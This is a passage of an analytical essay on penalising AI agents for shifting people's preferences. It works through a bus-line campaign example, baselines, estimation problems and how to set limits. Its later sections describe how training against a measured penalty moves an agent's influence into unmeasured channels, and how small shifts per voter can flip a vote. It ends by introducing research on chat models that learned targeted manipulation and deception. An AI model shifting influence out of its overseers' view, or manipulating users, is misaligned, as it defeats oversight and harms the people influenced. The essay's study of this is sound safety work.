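Another case in the paper's appendix has the same payoffs and dynamics as Bob's. Diana is lying on the couch scrolling through her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When tired, Diana gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to being nudged. When energised, she gives 100 to being nudged and −100 to being left alone, and she scores the times when she is tired the same way.

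Many people who object to converting Bob would accept nudging Diana. The payoffs and probabilities are identical in the two cases, so an objective that uses only those numbers can't treat them differently. If Bob should be left alone and Diana nudged, it will get one of them wrong. (Carroll and colleagues don't insist on nudging Diana, which might be paternalistic.) A designer with only these two cases could pick a separate objective for each. But nobody can list in advance all the cases an open-ended agent will face, so its designer needs either one rule for all of them or a way for the agent to recognise the difference.

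### Doing nothing in a contested town

In the bus line example, the do-nothing baseline could mean several things, and the shift attributed to the same campaign by the agent depends on which one is used. Suppose 45% of voters want the line today, and 52% would want it after the agent's campaign. If nobody would have campaigned without the agent, support would have stayed at 45%, so the agent's induced shift is 7 percentage points. If opponents of the line would have campaigned unanswered, support would have fallen to 38%, and the shift is 14 points. If the charity would have hired human campaigners instead and reached 50%, the shift is 2 points.

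Opponents may also have an agent. Suppose the two agents move opinion 7 points in opposite directions, so that support ends where it began. Neither agent has caused a shift if the baseline is initial preferences, but each has caused a 7-point shift if the baseline is what would have happened without that agent. If the opponents campaign only because the charity does, however, removing the charity's agent would remove both campaigns.

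Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the do-nothing policy is hard to define. In one example they treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and call the choice somewhat arbitrary. Researchers who measure how far social media algorithms amplify content have the same difficulty, and have compared platforms with chronological feeds, other recommenders, random recommendations and no platform at all. Where doing nothing is especially hard to define, Carroll and colleagues advise more caution about influence. A designer can follow that advice by computing the shift under several baselines and using the largest. For the bus line, however, this means penalising the agent for a 14-point shift, even though its campaign mostly answers its opponents.

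The agent's task creates a further problem, because the charity asked for honest persuasion. Learning that the bus will stop at the hospital moves a voter off the do-nothing course as surely as believing a false rumour does, so constrained reward would forbid the agent to tell her about the stop.

One option is to treat beliefs as part of the world and penalise only changes in what people care about. Carroll and colleagues think that a change of belief should generally not count as a change in someone's reward function, although current methods of learning people's preferences mix the two. If beliefs were exempt, the agent could tell voters about the hospital stop without penalty, but it could also lie to them without penalty. The designer would therefore also have to score outcomes as voters with accurate beliefs would, which is feasible for bus timetables but much harder for the claim that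 the town would be better with fewer cars.

The unanimity rule becomes almost impossible to satisfy at this scale. If the designer extends it to every version of every voter, one resident who would lose a parking space can veto the campaign. Suppose, generously, that each voter has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of having some reachable self that objects, independently of the others. The chance that none of 20,000 voters has such a self is 0.999^20,000, or about two in a billion. Even if each voter's chance is one in ten thousand, the chance of unanimity is only about 14%.

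Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could instead treat the combined preferences of a group as a single changing reward function. Unanimity would then apply only to the collective preferences the town might come to have, which is much easier to satisfy. But the designer would have to choose how to combine the preferences of 20,000 people, and adding up their scores would let many small gains outweigh a serious loss to a few.

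### Which changes count as legitimate

Philosophers have looked for tests that depend on more than the size of a change. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein, whose work Carroll and colleagues review, proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as they themselves judge afterwards. The converted Bob would approve of his own conversion, so this test fails when manipulation succeeds. Richard Pettigrew proposed a stricter test, which requires people to judge both before and after the nudge that it benefits them. The unanimity rule extends his idea to long sequences of actions.

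Pettigrew's test handles honest persuasion better than a distance measure does. The voter who hears about the hospital stop would probably have said beforehand that she wanted to know, and she is glad afterwards. The man who comes to want a town with fewer cars is a harder case, because the question had never mattered to him and he may have had no opinion on whether anyone should raise it.

Pettigrew suggests that people making decisions about their own lives use a weighted average of the preferences of their past, present and future selves. A simple version for Bob gives weight w to the original Bob and 1 − w to the converted one. Each step without content then scores 10w − 100(1 − w), and each showing scores −100w + 100(1 − w). Leaving him alone scores higher only if w is above about 0.65. The same weights would give the same answer for Diana, so a designer who wants to nudge her has to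 weight her selves differently, for reasons not found in the payoffs. Carroll and colleagues add that someone who reconsiders the weights at every decision may make inconsistent plans.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) argues that people can rationally set out to acquire values they don't yet have, such as when a student takes a music class to learn to love music. The student acts on reasons that she knows she grasps only partly, and expects to understand them better as she learns. Carroll and colleagues nonetheless list Callard among philosophers who see no rational basis for decisions that change the self. On her view, an assistant could properly help Derek become a poet if he were working towards it himself.

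Nora Ammann, who has written on legitimate value change and AI alignment, also considers how a change comes about, particularly how far the person directs it. This would distinguish a resident who reads and checks the agent's figures from one who absorbs a slogan through repetition, even if both end up with the same opinion. A designer who wanted to penalise only the second kind of change would need a record of how each resident's opinion changed, as well as the final opinion. The 2024 model cannot directly express what people think about being influenced, because its reward functions score events in the world, not the change from one θ to another. The 2024 paper suggests extending the model.

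Kanwal and Tran (2026) go further and drop the aim of keeping people near a baseline. They point out that preferences change with age, circumstances and experience, and that institutions shape some of them on purpose, as when schools teach tolerance or health campaigns discourage smoking. Choosing something can also make people value it more, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Many residents may have had no settled view of the bus line before the campaign began, and so no initial preference for a penalty to protect.

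The Constructive Alignment proposal treats preference development as something to steer within limits, as an engineer steers a changing physical system. The AI's actions and the design of the interaction affect both the world and how the person evaluates it. Under the proposal, a person's values should stay coherent as they develop, rest on sound knowledge, and remain within bounds that guard against manipulation. The person should endorse this development on reflection, and it should leave them more capable under uncertainty.

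Requiring that new preferences rest on sound knowledge can distinguish Bob from Diana where comparing payoffs cannot, because his new tastes depend on false beliefs and hers come from having exercised. Endorsement is a less reliable standard, since a successful manipulator can get people to endorse the change. A designer would also need a way to measure whether a change meets each standard before using it in a training score. People on opposite sides of a campaign may well disagree about whether a given change of mind rests on sound knowledge.

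### Acceptable without being optimal

Carroll and colleagues accept that there may be no correct definition of the best policy for people whose preferences change. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without one. Similarly, societies hold elections even though theorists have proved that no method of combining different people's preferences can meet every reasonable demand. They think designers will have to choose between adding value only where it is unambiguous, which favours inaction, and making contestable decisions about which influence is acceptable.

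This reply is convincing for rules of conduct. A town can require campaigners to be truthful and to say who pays them, and accept the result of the vote without agreeing on how opinion ought to have developed. The reply is less convincing for a training score. Human campaigners usually have some idea of what such rules are for, but training reinforces whatever earns the most points, including kinds of influence that a rough definition misses.

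For the bus-line agent, a defensible compromise would be to use an ordinary campaign run by people as the baseline, and to fix that baseline before the agent starts work. The designer could exempt preference changes that come from accurate information with a named source, and penalise the rest. The charity would have to defend the baseline to the town as a political choice, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. The designer would also have to work out how much of each voter's change came from the exempt information and how much came from the agent's other actions.

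## Estimating the shift over long periods, many people and unmodelled channels

Once the baseline is fixed, the designer has to estimate how far the agent would move people from it. This is harder for the bus-line agent than for the 2022 recommender, because the campaign lasts a year among people who talk to one another, and part of its influence passes through the newspaper and the council. Both estimates are also difficult because nobody can observe a preference directly.

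### How errors grow with the length of a project

Suppose that at each step a learned dynamics model puts at most a share e of the probability on the wrong next state. With e = 0.01, if the model gives a voter a 30% chance of changing her mind this week, the true chance is between 29% and 31%. Suppose also that the designer records a score between 0 and 1 at every step, such as whether the voter still holds her baseline preference, and adds up the scores. A standard result in reinforcement learning, the simulation lemma, limits how wrong the predicted total can be:

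1. At the start, the model has the voter's state right, so the first score is exact.
2. Each step misplaces at most a further e of the probability. After t steps, the model has therefore misplaced at most t × e.
3. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the expected score at that step is wrong by at most t × e.
4. Adding up 0, e, 2e and so on to (H − 1)e, for a run of H steps, gives

total error ≤ e × H(H − 1)/2.

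The bound on the error grows with the square of the number of steps because an early mistake affects every later score. With e = 0.01, the bound is 0.45 out of a possible 10 at 10 steps, and 199 out of a possible 200 at 200 steps, which is a little over nine months if the agent takes one step each working day. At that length, the bound is not useful to the designer because it is almost as large as the full range of possible totals.

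The true worst case is less extreme. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, pointed out that the usual derivation goes on adding errors after the model has no probability left to misplace. The share that the model still has right after t steps is at least (1 − e)^t, which never falls below zero. Adding up the remaining shares gives

largest possible error = H − (1 − (1 − e)^H)/e,

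which is 0.44 at 10 steps and about 113 at 200.

Lobel and Parr also constructed a case that reaches this limit, which is easy to apply to the town. The model predicts that a voter who supports the line will always support it. In reality, she has a 1% chance at each step of turning against it for good. After 10 steps the model is wrong about fewer than 10% of such voters, but after 200 steps it is wrong about 87% of them. A designer who checked only the predictions for the next step would see an error of one percentage point. The induced shift is the difference between two such forecasts, so in the worst case their errors add up.

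Real errors are usually smaller than this bound. The model may be too high for some people and too low for others, and mistakes fade if people tend to return to their earlier views. If a tenth of any discrepancy disappears at each step, the misplaced probability never exceeds 10e, and the total error at 200 steps is at most about 19. The bound also uses the largest error in any situation, including those the agent never brings about, but a forecast can be accurate if the one-step errors are small in the situations that the policy leads to. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that bad long forecasts probably result more from large one-step errors than from the way errors accumulate.

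These exceptions help least with the changes that are most important to catch, because those changes don't fade and a new agent leads people into situations missing from the old records. Researchers who train systems inside learned models often keep the simulated runs short for this reason. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives fewer than ten steps as typical, about the length of the simulated histories in the 2022 experiment.

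A designer can do without a dynamics model by reusing records of an earlier system. This method, called importance sampling, gives each recorded history a weight according to how much more likely the new policy was to produce it:

weight = product over all steps of (probability of the action under the new policy ÷ probability under the old one).

Suppose the new policy always sends a certain kind of letter, and the old one did so five times in six. The ratio is then 1.2 at every step. After 10 steps the weight is about 6, because the old policy sent that kind of letter at every step in about one history in six. After 200 steps the weight is about 7 × 10^15, and the designer would need roughly that many records to expect one in which the old policy did the same.

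*Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) reviews results showing that, under some additional assumptions, the variance of such estimates must grow exponentially with the number of steps. In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found conditions under which the variance of refined versions of the method grows only polynomially, but they also showed that the refinements don't always reduce variance over a finite number of steps. The old system's records contain nothing to reweight for actions it never took, and an agent that writes its own letters takes such actions all the time.

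### Short-term measures that stand in for long-term effects

Online platforms similarly want to know how a change to their service will affect users months later, but most of their experiments last between three days and three months. Some therefore use a surrogate index, which predicts a long-term outcome from short-term measures such as clicks and return visits. The bus line's designer could likewise survey residents two weeks after a letter and use the answers to predict their votes.

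Such measures have worked well for the decisions platforms use them to make. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) examined experiments on Netflix's personalisation algorithms and found that two weeks of data led to the same decision about launching a change as two months of data in about 95% of cases. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, most of whom thought that effects rarely change sign over time. Researchers at Microsoft had looked for an experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction, but found none.

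The known exceptions include changes to content quality, which are close to the concern behind a preference-shift penalty. In two such cases, the early effect on use later reversed. Facebook switched off some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower, watch time fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks but was higher than in the comparison group after three months.

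The size of an effect is also less stable than its sign. In an experiment at the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the amount of advertising could more than double between two months and a year. At Pinterest, a notification badge raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later. A platform can tolerate such changes if it only has to decide whether to launch a feature, but a designer who has to keep an induced shift below a ceiling can't, because the estimate might be half the true value.

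*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out two assumptions behind the surrogate index. Surrogacy means that the short-term measures capture everything about the treatment that matters for the long-term outcome. Comparability means that short-term and long-term outcomes are related in the same way in the new experiment as in the data the designer used to learn the index. An agent that keeps working violates surrogacy, because what it does in month six affects the vote but can't appear in a survey from month one. Comparability is also doubtful if the earlier data come from campaigns run by people. Sigerson and colleagues report general agreement that an index works well only for experiments of the same kind, and that an index learned from notifications could be very misleading about ranking changes.

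The platforms' evidence is about engagement and revenue, which they can measure for as long as a user stays. Building an index for preferences would first require surveying the same people over months or years. The workshop's participants also agreed that validating an index requires at least some long experiments.

### People who influence one another

An experiment can measure an effect without any model of how people change. The bus-line agent could write to a randomly chosen half of the town, and the designer could compare the two halves. But this comparison gives the effect of the whole campaign only if a letter to one resident does not affect other residents. Statisticians call such effects between people "interference".

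Suppose a letter raises its reader's support for the line by 4 percentage points, and conversation raises everyone's support by 6 points multiplied by the share of the town that received letters. Writing to everyone would then add 10 points. In the experiment, where half the town receives letters, readers gain 7 points and the others gain 3, so comparing the two groups gives an estimate of 4 points.

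Suppose instead that the campaign annoys people, and conversation lowers everyone's support by as much as it raised it before. Writing to everyone would then lower support for the line by 2 points. In the experiment, readers gain 1 point and the others lose 3, so the difference between the two groups is again 4 points. The designer would get the same result from a campaign that raises support by 10 points as from one that lowers it by 2.

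The usual remedy is to randomise groups instead of individuals, so that people who influence one another receive the same treatment. *Differences-in-Neighbors for Network Interference in Experiments* (2025) mentions clusters based on geography, time and known social networks. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) reports that Meta has used algorithms that find communities in its social graph and that LinkedIn has developed its own clustering method.

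Larger clusters contain more of the conversation, which reduces the bias, but they leave fewer units to compare. People in the same neighbourhood also tend to resemble one another, so each additional neighbour adds less information than a stranger would. A standard approximation for n people in clusters of size m is

equivalent number of independent people = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between people in the same cluster. If the town's 20,000 voters live in 20 neighbourhoods of 1,000, a correlation of only 0.02 reduces them to the equivalent of about 950 people. *Inspection-Guided Randomization* (2024) warns that experiments with few clusters have little statistical power, and that well-separated clusters may be hard to find in the first place.

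Even a well-designed experiment can miss some of the interference. *Causal Inference in Social Platforms Under Approximate Interference Networks* (2024) studies experiments in which researchers observe only an approximation of the network through which people affect one another. A list of online friends, for example, omits the people someone talks to at work. A platform also can't easily measure how much bias remains. *Journey to the Centre of Cluster* (2026) reports that its researchers could not observe the true total effect in real experiments, partly because many other experiments and changes were running at the same time.

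In the bus-line town, everyone shares one council and one main newspaper, so the whole town is a single cluster for effects that pass through either of them. An experiment that captured those effects would need many towns, each with its own vote. A company whose agents run hundreds of local campaigns might arrange that, but a charity with one campaign could not.

Large platforms can run experiments on a scale few others can match. Sigerson and colleagues put the number at 10,000 to more than 100,000 a year for platforms with over ten million monthly users. Such experiments can also measure attitudes, as Gauthier and colleagues did in their study of X's feed. But that study switched individual users from one feed to another, so it could not show what would happen to opinion if everyone's feed changed at once.

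An agent adapts as it learns about the town, so an experiment in spring measures a campaign that may have changed by autumn. Sigerson and colleagues list treatments that change over time as an unsolved problem in long experiments. Experiments also give results only after the agent has acted on people, whereas a training penalty needs an estimate for every candidate policy. They are therefore more useful for checking and correcting a model than for replacing it.

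### Channels missing from the model

An experiment can detect an effect that nobody expected, provided the effect differs between the groups being compared. A dynamics model includes only the channels that its designer specified or its data contain. Suppose the bus-line model covers letters and newspaper stories, and the agent persuades the council to run a free trial bus. If the model has no link between the trial bus and residents' preferences, it predicts the same preferences over time with the bus as without it, so the estimated induced shift is zero, however many residents come to like the bus.

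Unlike the error in a noisy estimate, the missing effect of the trial bus isn't included in the model's margin of uncertainty, and more data about letters won't improve the estimate of it. Training then favours influence through the missing channel, because that influence carries no penalty.

The designer could add the council to the model, but would have little data to learn from. The 2022 method had 10,000 recorded histories and a choice model, whereas a council might consider a free trial bus once in a generation. Its decision depends on bargaining among members, officials and outside groups, which no standard formula describes. The designer would also have to predict how riding the bus changes what people want. A rough guess is better than leaving the effect at zero, but the penalty for this channel then depends entirely on that guess.

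Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give reasons to think that effects through institutions could be large. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human work and cooperation. For example, a government that needs its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them educated and fairly content. As AI takes over more of the work, this dependence weakens, and the systems can drift away from what people want.

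Culture matters most for a preference-shift penalty because it shapes preferences as well as reflecting them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to write, select and pass on a growing share of what people read and watch. They also expect changes in one part of society, such as the economy, to spread to others. They cite the tobacco industry, which for decades used its economic power to influence government policy and public attitudes. A model of how smokers responded to individual advertisements would have missed much of that influence.

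They add that this drift can happen even if every AI system meets its own local goal. A penalty calculated separately for each agent has the same weakness. Suppose ten agents each send the local newspaper similar material about the bus line, and the newspaper would print the story if any one of them sent it. Removing a single agent changes nothing, so each agent's induced shift is zero when the other nine are in its baseline. If all ten were removed, the newspaper wouldn't print the story and the vote might go differently. To count this effect, a designer would have to estimate the agents' joint influence and then decide how to divide it among them.

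*Gradual Disempowerment* argues from incentives and historical comparisons, and it doesn't measure how large such effects are. Its main concern is the loss of human influence, which can happen without any change in what people want. One objection is that institutions restrain one another, as when states regulate markets. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same connections can spread harm, since companies also lobby states. Both happen, and nobody can yet say which will dominate. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as the share of widely consumed content that AI produces, but they acknowledge that many societal systems have no external standard for judging how well they serve people. Such measures could warn a designer that a channel is becoming important, but they would not show how much one agent's actions had changed anyone's preferences.

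### Preferences that behaviour does not reveal

Even with a complete list of channels, a designer can record only what people do, such as how they click, vote and answer surveys. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone does not determine the preferences behind it.

A person can be described by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because one can always choose a planner that ignores R and outputs the observed behaviour.

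A resident who votes for the bus line may therefore want it, may have no preference and vote out of habit, or may hate it and reliably do the opposite of what she wants. More observation won't show which is true, because each explanation can be extended to fit everything she does. Whatever an AI then does on her behalf, there is some reward function that fits her behaviour and under which the AI's loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

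Preferring simple explanations, as scientists usually do, does not rule out the strange ones here. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. The strange explanations are among the simplest by this measure, because a short program can construct them directly from the behaviour. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the program's length, so a person's true preferences and their exact opposite are about equally simple.

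They also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation most people would find reasonable is more complex, because it has to describe each human bias in detail. For example, experiments have found that irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and a full description would have to explain why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The 2022 choice model has the same ambiguity. It predicts choices from the product of the consistency β and the preferences u, so reversing the sign of both leaves every prediction unchanged. The method avoids this by assuming that β is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what they like.

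That assumption is sensible, and the theorem does not rule out using it to learn preferences. People regularly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and suggest building some of these into AI systems. A penalty also depends only on the change in a person's preferences, so an assumption that is wrong in the same way before and after may do little harm.

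This defence weakens when the agent affects the planner as well. Suppose the agent sends reminders late at night with a false deadline, and a tired resident signs a petition for the bus line. A model that assumes a constant planner would record a new preference for buses. If the agent does change what she wants, but she keeps voting as before out of habit, the same model would record no change. Surveys help, but answering a survey is also behaviour, so a designer has to assume something about how honestly and carefully people answer.

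### Language models as simulated populations

Language models could help with several of these problems. They are trained on a vast amount of writing by and about people, so a designer can ask one about an action that no dataset covers, such as the trial bus. They can also use what people say about themselves in interviews, not only what people choose.

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments involving 105,165 people. Across 476 effects, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.85, at least as good as that of human forecasters. However, correlation is a weak test of predictions meant for use in a penalty, because doubling the size of every predicted effect would leave the correlation unchanged. Earlier simulations often exaggerated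 effects.

Newer models can also predict effect sizes. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, and compared the models' forecasts with results published after their training data ended. GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Its average error was higher, at 0.098, because some forecasts were far off. Part of the measured error came from chance variation in the studies. The models also judged their own uncertainty fairly well, and gave wider ranges for effects that were harder to predict.

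For a vote in which about half the town supports the line, 0.053 standard deviations is about 2.6 percentage points, and 0.098 is about 5. An estimate that accurate would be useful for a campaign that shifts support by 7 points, though it could not reliably distinguish a 5-point shift from a 7-point one. It would be far too coarse for judging a single letter, because if 200 equally effective actions produced the 7 points, each would contribute less than 0.04 points.

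A designer also has to know whether a simulator is accurate for the population in question. Comparing simulated answers with real ones can mislead, because a simulator that does well on this check may still misestimate the effects of an intervention. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 real participants from 62 countries in an experiment on climate attitudes. The simulated answers were about as close to people's real answers as the predictions of simple regression models, but the estimated effects of the interventions were wrong by about 9 percentage points, roughly twice the regressions' error. The regressions had the advantage of learning from real answers in the same data.

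Prompting the models with examples from similar people brought the simulated answers closest to the real ones but increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of nine comparisons. The simulated link between belief and action was also too strong. The correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was 0.11 among real participants, but between 0.39 and 0.75 in the simulations for one of the models. A designer who relied on such a simulator might expect a change in residents' opinions to change their behaviour when it would not.

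Li and Ji used small, older models such as GPT-4o-mini, so their error figures probably overstate what current models get wrong. Their point about validation still applies. Before release, a designer has plenty of data on what residents think now but none on how they would respond to the agent. The designer can therefore only validate against current opinions, and that check failed in Li and Ji's study.

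Simulating particular people is harder than predicting averages. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested "digital twins", language models that imitate individuals using their answers to more than 500 questions. Across 164 outcomes in 19 new studies, the correlation between people's responses and their twins' was only about 0.20. The twins' average response differed from the people's by 0.35 standard deviations, almost three times the effect of X's algorithm on political views. The detailed personal data improved the correlation, but the twins predicted individual answers no more accurately than a model given only people's demographic details.

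Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, got better results than the digital twins by using two-hour interviews and surveys of 1,052 Americans. Their latest simulations, which use Claude Opus 5.5, matched the real person's answer on 72.8% of questions from a standard social survey. The participants repeated their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time two weeks later, and always guessing the most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time. A stronger model and questions about settled attitudes may explain part of the improvement. But in economic games with real money, the interviews and surveys brought no improvement over demographic details alone.

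These tests support using language models to get a first estimate for channels that a purpose-built model omits. But in all of them researchers had fixed the questions or treatments in advance, whereas an open-ended agent chooses its next action after seeing how people responded to the last. Vivalt found that forecasts were more accurate when study plans were longer, and nobody can write a full plan of what such an agent will do. If the designer describes the free trial bus to a language model, the model's estimate can replace the zero in the penalty, but the estimate stays at zero for any action that nobody has thought to describe.

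## Setting the limit and training the agent against it

An estimate of the induced shift affects an agent only once it enters the training objective, either as a penalty with weight λ or as a hard limit on the shift.

### A weight or a ceiling

Developers often choose the weight because training can then still maximise a single number. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is often the wrong choice for a non-negotiable requirement. A designer who sets λ to 0.3 can learn how much shift that allows only by training the agent and measuring the result, and has to train again if the shift is too large. In one of the paper's examples, it took seven full training runs to find a weight that left a neural network with half its parameters. A weight is also easy to relax quietly, because lowering λ looks like routine tuning, whereas raising a ceiling from three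 points to five plainly permits more influence.

Sometimes no weight produces the result the designer wants. Suppose the bus line needs a shift of about five percentage points to win. The agent's chance of winning then rises slowly for small shifts, steeply around five points and slowly again beyond that. A ceiling of three points leads to a three-point campaign, because every extra point improves the agent's chances. No value of λ leads to a three-point campaign. Up to five points, each additional point adds more to the chance of winning than the one before, so if the agent gains by going to three points, it gains more by continuing. As λ rises, the agent jumps from campaigning past five points to not campaigning at all. Ramirez and colleagues prove that the same kind of jump occurs in a small mathematical example.

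They suggest letting the weight adjust itself during training:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (measured shift − ceiling)),

where η is a small step size. The weight grows while the shift is above the ceiling and shrinks once it is below. In one test, a classifier had to give one of two classes an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights landed on that target, and the closest one gave an accuracy of 74%. The self-adjusting weight reached the target with 15 of 20 step sizes, at 84% accuracy.

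This method can oscillate unless the designer damps the updates, and a ceiling that holds in training may not hold afterwards. The method also limits only the shift that the designer's model measures, so neither the ceiling nor the penalty restricts influence through a channel missing from the model.

Ramirez and colleagues still favour a weight for things that a designer merely wants to discourage and that have no clear threshold. Preference change is partly like that, since nobody knows how many points of influence are too many. A mixed form charges nothing up to a threshold and a weighted amount beyond it. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes one for chatbots that mirror their users' emotions too closely:

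penalty = λ × max(0, similarity − τ),

where the similarity is between the emotional tone of the user's message and that of the reply. The suggested values, 0.1 for λ and 0.3 for τ, are theoretical starting points.

For one narrow kind of influence, a designer can convert a ceiling exactly into a weight. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with a user's false belief. Their ceiling requires that training make the model no more likely to agree than it was before. They prove that the policy which meets this ceiling with the least change to the ordinary training result comes from subtracting λ from the reward of every agreeing reply, where

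λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)).

Here β is how hard training pushes towards high rewards, m₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) over the original model's agreeing replies, and m₀ is the same average over its replies that correct the user. If every agreeing reply earns 2 points and every correcting reply earns 1.5, λ is 0.5, which cancels the advantage of agreeing. If correcting replies already earn more, λ is zero.

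The formula gives a separate λ for each prompt. Shapira and colleagues consider this too resource-intensive at scale and likely to generalise badly, so they also derive a single λ that keeps average agreement at its old level. But agreement could still rise sharply for some users if it fell for others.

### A limit for each voter and a limit for the town

A limit on influence over a whole town raises a similar problem. Suppose that without the agent, the expected vote on the bus line would be 9,850 for and 10,150 against. The agent then raises each of the 20,000 voters' probability of voting yes by one percentage point, which shifts the expected result to 10,050 for and 9,950 against. The agent has reversed the expected outcome while staying within any limit per voter above one point. If each voter is about equally likely to vote either way and decides independently, the line's chance of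 winning rises from about 2% to about 76%.

A designer could easily miss a shift of this size, because the best forecasts described in the previous section had a median error equivalent to about 2.6 points in a close vote.

If the designer could measure the total, a limit on it would rule out the campaign. With a ceiling of 100 extra expected votes, the agent could get the line to only 9,950. But the total doesn't measure how the agent distributes its influence. The agent could also gain 200 votes by finding 400 susceptible people, 2% of the town, and raising each one's probability of voting yes by 50 points. The total and the average would be the same as in the first campaign, but the agent would have changed 400 people a great deal. A total limit of 250 votes would allow this, while an individual limit of five points would prevent it. A designer who cares about both the effect on individual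 voters and the result of the vote therefore needs both limits.

The total limit is harder to choose. Two hundred votes decide this election but wouldn't change a landslide, and nobody knows the margin until polling day. Each voter who switches from no to yes narrows the margin by two votes. If the designer sets the limit below half the expected margin (150 votes in this example), the agent can't be expected to win by persuasion, which is what the charity hired it to do. The limit also has to cover all of the charity's agents together, or the charity could get around it by running two agents that move 100 votes each.

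An individual limit is less strict than requiring all selves to agree, which would let a single objecting voter stop the campaign. But a limit that suits one setting may not suit another. In a Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India interacted with an AI model on public policy, finance or health. Manipulation differed between subjects, and also differed significantly between countries. A designer who set a limit for letters about buses would have to measure again before using it for an agent that sells pensions.

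### How influence moves to unmeasured channels

Even well-chosen limits apply only to the influence the designer measures, and training against them can shift influence to channels the designer doesn't measure. Suppose the bus-line agent needs 10 units of influence. It gets x units from letters, which the designer measures, and y units from a free trial bus, which the designer doesn't. The agent's total effort is (x² + y²)/2, so each further unit from either channel takes more effort than the last.

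Without a penalty, the agent minimises its effort by taking 5 units from each channel. The designer now adds a penalty of 4x² on the letters. Since y = 10 − x, the agent minimises

x²/2 + 4x² + (10 − x)²/2.

The minimum is where 9x = 10 − x, so x is 1 and y is 9. Measured influence has fallen by 80%, from 5 units to 1, but total influence is still 10. A designer who looked only at the measured channel would conclude that the penalty had worked well.

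The result depends on assuming that the agent needs a fixed amount of influence. Suppose instead that it earns 5 points for every unit, with no target to reach. It again starts with 5 units from each channel, but the penalty now reduces the letters to about 0.56 units and leaves the trial bus at 5. Total influence falls by 44%. The agent has no reason to do more through the trial bus, because the points it gains and loses from an extra unit there haven't changed.

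Influence can move even without a fixed target if both channels draw on the same limited resource, such as the agent's working time. If effort costs (x + y)²/4, so that only the total matters, the penalty moves everything to the trial bus:

| What the agent earns, and what effort costs | Letters and trial bus without the penalty | Letters and trial bus with the penalty | Change in total influence |
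|---|---|---|---|
| Needs 10 units, separate costs | 5 and 5 | 1 and 9 | None |
| 5 points per unit, separate costs | 5 and 5 | 0.56 and 5 | −44% |
| 5 points per unit, shared cost | 10 in any split | 0 and 10 | None |

A recommender that earns engagement click by click may be closest to the second row. The bus-line agent is closer to the first, because it needs a majority and gains nothing from extra votes. The penalty raises the combined total of effort and penalty for its campaign from 25 to 45, of which 41 is effort and 4 is the penalty. The agent will therefore give up if winning is worth 40 to it, but if winning is worth 50, it will carry on with as much influence as before.

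Economists study the same problem in employment, where an employer can reward only the work it observes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects the design of AI rewards to this literature, including a 1991 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse a more general model in which resources are limited and the AI's objective covers only some of the many features of the world that a person cares about. They identify the conditions under which optimising such an objective indefinitely makes the person's overall situation arbitrarily bad. They also show that the person can do better by updating the objective over time or letting it refer to every feature.

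### Language models trained on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, observed both targeting and a move to less visible influence when they trained language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training. It talked to users simulated by other language models, and the users' ratings of the conversations worked like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers reinforced the behavior that was rated well, then repeated the process with each updated model.

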